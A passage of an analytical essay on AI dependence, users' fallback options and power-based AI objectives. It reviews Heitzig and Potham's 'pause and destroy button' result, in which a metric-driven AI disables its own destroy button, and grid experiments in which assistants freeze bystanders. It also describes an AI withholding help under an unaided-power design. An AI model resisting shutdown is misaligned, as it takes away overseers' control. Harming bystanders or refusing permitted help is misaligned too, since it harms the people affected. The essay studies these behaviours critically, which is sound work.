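If a devoted owner made the chance of withdrawal 1 in 10,000, Ben's score would be 3.998, almost the same as that of someone with a secure benefit. Carter and Kramer's view of freedom implies roughly the same result. But a low chance of withdrawal doesn't rule out leverage, because a provider can raise that chance whenever Ben refuses a demand.

The metric can count leverage if its list of goals is detailed enough. Suppose Ben could pursue each of his 16 goals while either criticising the provider or keeping quiet. That makes 32 combinations, or 5 bits. If the provider would certainly cut him off for criticising it, leaving him one goal, only 17 combinations remain, or about 4.1 bits. Ben loses about 0.9 bits even if he keeps quiet and the provider never acts. But the AI can work this out only if its model of the world includes how the provider would react,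 and a company may not want to train its own product to treat the company as a threat.

The AI could also reduce its own discretion. Heitzig and Potham show that it would often make binding commitments about its future behaviour, since people can plan better when they know what it will do. In their earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), the AI has a stronger reason to commit, because it assumes that people plan for the worst action it has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say this assumption is meant only to encourage commitments, not to be realistic.

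Even in that version, the final score depends on what the AI expects to do, so an unused power to withdraw benefits lowers the score only by changing how people plan. This is close to Ingham and Lovett's test for domination, which also depends on behaviour. A commitment by the AI binds only the AI, so it could not have stopped the US order on Claude Fable 5.

### Planning for failure

In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham propose a remedy for dependence that resembles the 10% risk in the example. Designers would add to the AI's model of the world a fixed chance, at every step, that the AI stops working, either temporarily or permanently. The AI would then have a reason to avoid plans that leave people helpless without it.

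They also suggest adding a small chance that the AI becomes corrupted and tries to minimise human power. This is a harsher test than failure, because a hostile tutor could lie to Leila or threaten to withhold help unless she obeyed, while a broken one would only leave her with her old textbooks. An AI that planned for this possibility should avoid gaining much leverage over people, even if it would never use that leverage in its present state. Republicans similarly ask for protection even against a human owner who turns hostile.

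The assumed chance of failure has to stay the same whatever the AI does. Otherwise the AI could improve its score by making itself harder to remove, which might well be easier than strengthening people's fallbacks.

### The pause button and the destroy button

In Heitzig and Potham's Proposition 10, an AI helps one person, who would have less power without it. The person may have a button that pauses the AI and another that destroys it, and the AI can disable either. A working button increases the person's power by one bit because it gives them another choice. But whenever the AI is paused or destroyed, they have only the power they would have without it.

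In most of the settings analyzed, the AI would leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because a pause would take away some of its help for a while and destruction would end all of it permanently. The AI would leave both buttons working if it thought the person was very unlikely to destroy it. It might disable even the pause button if it expected frequent pauses or if the person relied heavily on the AI.

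In the paper's simulation, the person has 100 bits of power with the AI and 90 without it. The AI allows pausing only if it expects to be paused less than about one-eleventh of the time. That limit seems too high. With the parameters set to 1, the proof uses a penalty of 1/y when the person has y bits of power, but the paper's main formula uses 1/2^y, which doubles the penalty for each bit lost. With the main formula, the limit falls to about one-thousandth of the time.

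The next table applies the main formula to Ana, Ben, and Cara, who gains nothing from the AI. It assumes that the AI discounts the future by 1% a step. The last row also assumes that each person keeps the AI paused 5% of the time.

| | Cara | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power lost while the AI is off | 0 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| Share of time paused above which the AI disables the pause button | No limit | 34% | 7% |
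| Chance of destruction per step above which it disables the destroy button | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 3,400 |

Dependence thus works against human control. Ben, who has the most to fear from an AI he cannot switch off, is also the least free to switch it off. Cara would lose no help by destroying the AI, but her column shows that it would still disable the button if it estimated more than a 1 in 200 chance of her pressing it at each step. This is because pressing the button uses up her choice, and the metric scores having a way out higher than taking it.

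Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether it is undesirable for the AI to resist being destroyed, since it would do so only when that increased human power by their metric. But people need an off switch most when the AI's calculations are wrong, including its estimate of how much people need the AI. The safety case for being able to withdraw Fable 5 applies here too. The assumed chance of corruption might give the AI a reason to keep the destroy button working, but Heitzig and Potham don't calculate how large that chance would have to be, and it would be simpler to put the button out of the AI's reach.

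### Helping one person at another's expense

An AI that looks after its user's power may reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using simulated 5 × 5 grids containing walls and movable boxes. An AI assistant helped one simulated person, the user, while a second person, the bystander, pursued separate goals. The researchers measured the bystander's control by how strongly the bystander's actions affected the situation three steps later.

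They trained assistants with two objectives. One maximised the user's control over the future, and the other inferred the user's current goal and helped with it. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less control than with an assistant that acted at random. Each figure comes from 100 generated layouts.

| What the assistant could do | Maximise the user's control | Help with the user's inferred goal |
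|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The objective mattered most when the assistant was most capable. Assistants that pursued the user's inferred goal often froze the bystander when the two people came close to each other. Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference. In some layouts, the assistant harmed the bystander by doing nothing. The bystander started trapped behind a box in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no need to go there.

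Yang and colleagues also tried an objective that added the user's and the bystander's control together. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's control in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached significantly fewer goals as a result.

The experiments used tiny worlds in which the simulated people never adapted to the assistant. Comparing the assistant with one that moved boxes at random also doesn't show how the bystander would have fared with no assistant. Still, the experiments show that an assistant can take away a bystander's options without aiming to, and the same could happen to fallbacks. If families left Leila's homework club because they had the AI tutor, each child's lessons helped close an alternative that all the children shared. A tutor that protected only its own pupil's fallback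 would not account for its effect on the other children's.

### What AI companies tell their models

No major developer is known to train its public models on a measure of human power. Anthropic and OpenAI instead publish documents that describe how their models should behave.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, and to give weight to their "long-term flourishing" as well as their immediate interests. Claude should not encourage people to rely on it when this is against their real interests, but reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve their coding. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide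 it while showing that it cares about their having other support. Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere.

This is a sensible test for most requests, but the result depends on what people consider when they reflect. Ben might endorse relying on Claude if he assumed it would always be available, but reconsider if he knew the provider could end the service with two weeks' notice. The passage on reliance doesn't mention that possibility.

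OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) aims to "maximize users' autonomy" as far as is safe and feasible. It also tells the model not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on itself. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company intends to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. These rules address attachment more directly than practical dependence, though a translator may lose her skill by relying on software she never felt attached to.

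Neither document protects users against withdrawal by the provider. Both mainly cover the model's behavior, not decisions by people such as the OpenAI managers who retired GPT-4o or the government official who had Fable 5 switched off. Better instructions to either model would not have changed those decisions, although they might have reduced what some users lost.

The documents do avoid the problem in Proposition 10. The constitution ranks human oversight above helpfulness, so Claude should not resist when the appropriate people want to stop it, however many users rely on it. OpenAI likewise tells its models not to pursue self-preservation or try to evade shutdown. This is the right priority while developers cannot be sure that a model's values are sound. It also means that users cannot rely on the model to resist withdrawal, so their security has to come from somewhere else.

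### What the existing tests miss

Developers who wanted to protect people's fallbacks would need to measure them. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether assistants ask clarifying questions, avoid manipulating users' values, correct misinformation, leave important decisions to the user, encourage learning and maintain social boundaries. Language models write and check the simulated users' requests and grade the assistants' replies. Overall, the assistants gave low to moderate support for users' agency. Anthropic's models did best on average but worst at avoiding value manipulation, so an overall score can hide a serious weakness.

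Of these, encouraging learning comes closest to protecting a fallback. However, the benchmark grades an assistant's replies, which can encourage learning without anyone learning from them. In the Turkish school experiment, researchers instead tested what students had learned by taking the AI away and giving them an exam.

*Who's in Charge?* studied real use on a much larger scale, using Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. The most common severe risk, found in 0.076% of conversations (about 1 in 1,300), was that the conversation could distort the user's beliefs about reality.

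The study defines disempowerment by "outcomes, not capacities", so losing a skill doesn't count unless the person needs it to see their situation accurately or to judge and act by their own values. By this definition, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS isn't disempowered. The definition is reasonable for studying manipulation, but it leaves out whether people can still do without the tool. GPS can be withdrawn, and until 2000 the US government deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate.

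The study does record reliance as a factor that may make disempowerment more likely. It found 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe signs of reliance, such as distress about message limits or about losing a conversation. In roughly a quarter of them, the user's other sources of support had collapsed. These users would have little to fall back on if they lost access to the AI, and the study shows that signs of reliance can be detected in ordinary use.

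But it examined each conversation separately, so it could not track how well anyone could cope without AI over time. Practical dependence may also not show up in a chat. Ben could send a short, cheerful request every morning for ten years, and nothing in those conversations would show that he had forgotten how to do the work. A developer could learn more by asking a sample of consenting users to try their usual tasks without AI once a year, or by studying how people manage during service outages.

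### Four ways to take account of withdrawal

Designers could count fallbacks in the AI's objective in at least three ways, or they could leave the matter to law. The table applies each approach to Ana and Ben.

| Design | Result for Ana and Ben | What the AI would tend to do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only unaided power | 2 bits and 0 bits | Teach, whatever the user asked for | It withholds useful help |
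| Assume a 10% risk of withdrawal | 3.62 and 2.68 | Help, but strengthen poor fallbacks | Some teaching is unwanted |
| Require a fallback of at least 2 bits | Ana passes, Ben fails | Help freely above the minimum | Some people can never reach the minimum |
| Leave it to law | 4 bits each | Help as asked | Fallbacks may keep getting worse |

An AI that counted only people's unaided power would get no credit for helping them do things they couldn't do alone. It might refuse to translate a letter from a hospital and offer a language course instead. It would offer nothing to a blind man who wanted his post read to him, since no lesson could replace that help. This design makes sense almost only for a tutor whose purpose is to leave pupils able to work without it.

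An objective that assumes some risk of withdrawal still credits the AI for helping, but the AI's choices depend heavily on how large that risk is assumed to be. Suppose the AI could raise the number of goals Ben can attain without it from 1 to 4 by teaching him, which would leave less time for helping. At a 10% risk, the AI would score better by teaching him even if the number of goals he could attain with its help fell from 16 to 7. At a 1% risk, teaching would score better only if that number fell no lower than 15. Ben might reasonably object to losing more than half of what the AI can do for him as insurance against a withdrawal he considers unlikely.

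The provider is poorly suited to choosing that number. A company that expects to keep serving Ben will honestly put the risk near zero, which ignores its leverage over him. A regulator could instead set a standard figure for services that people's livelihoods depend on, much as building codes require a beam to carry more than its expected load. The figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but the provider could not lower it by promising to behave well.

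A minimum fallback would interfere less with people like Ana, who already have enough. Heitzig and Potham mention a related option, in which an AI assists its user as long as human power does not fall over time. But their limit counts power that depends on the AI, so Ben could lose his fallback without the AI violating the limit. Designers would need a separate lower limit on what each person could do without the AI.

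Some people could not reach a fixed minimum, and the AI might pester them with lessons or refuse to help until they did. A better rule would be that the AI should not leave anyone's fallback worse than it would have been otherwise. Reading the blind man's post to him would meet this rule because it takes nothing away from him. An adult should also be free to let a skill lapse, as long as the AI explains what depends on it. The AI could offer Ben a monthly practice session and stop asking if he said no.

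Leaving the matter to law avoids this paternalism. The assistant does what Ben asks, and the law entitles him to notice, reasons, his data and perhaps an appeal. Law can also bind the companies that make most withdrawal decisions, while an AI's objective cannot. But laws take a long time to pass, legislatures can repeal them, and they may be of little use against a bankrupt provider or a foreign government.

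Legal rules on notice and data make it easier for people to switch services and give them time to find a substitute, while the way an AI is designed to behave day to day affects whether they can still do the work themselves. Six months' notice might be enough for Ben to find another service that covered his languages, but probably not to relearn a trade he had stopped practising years before.
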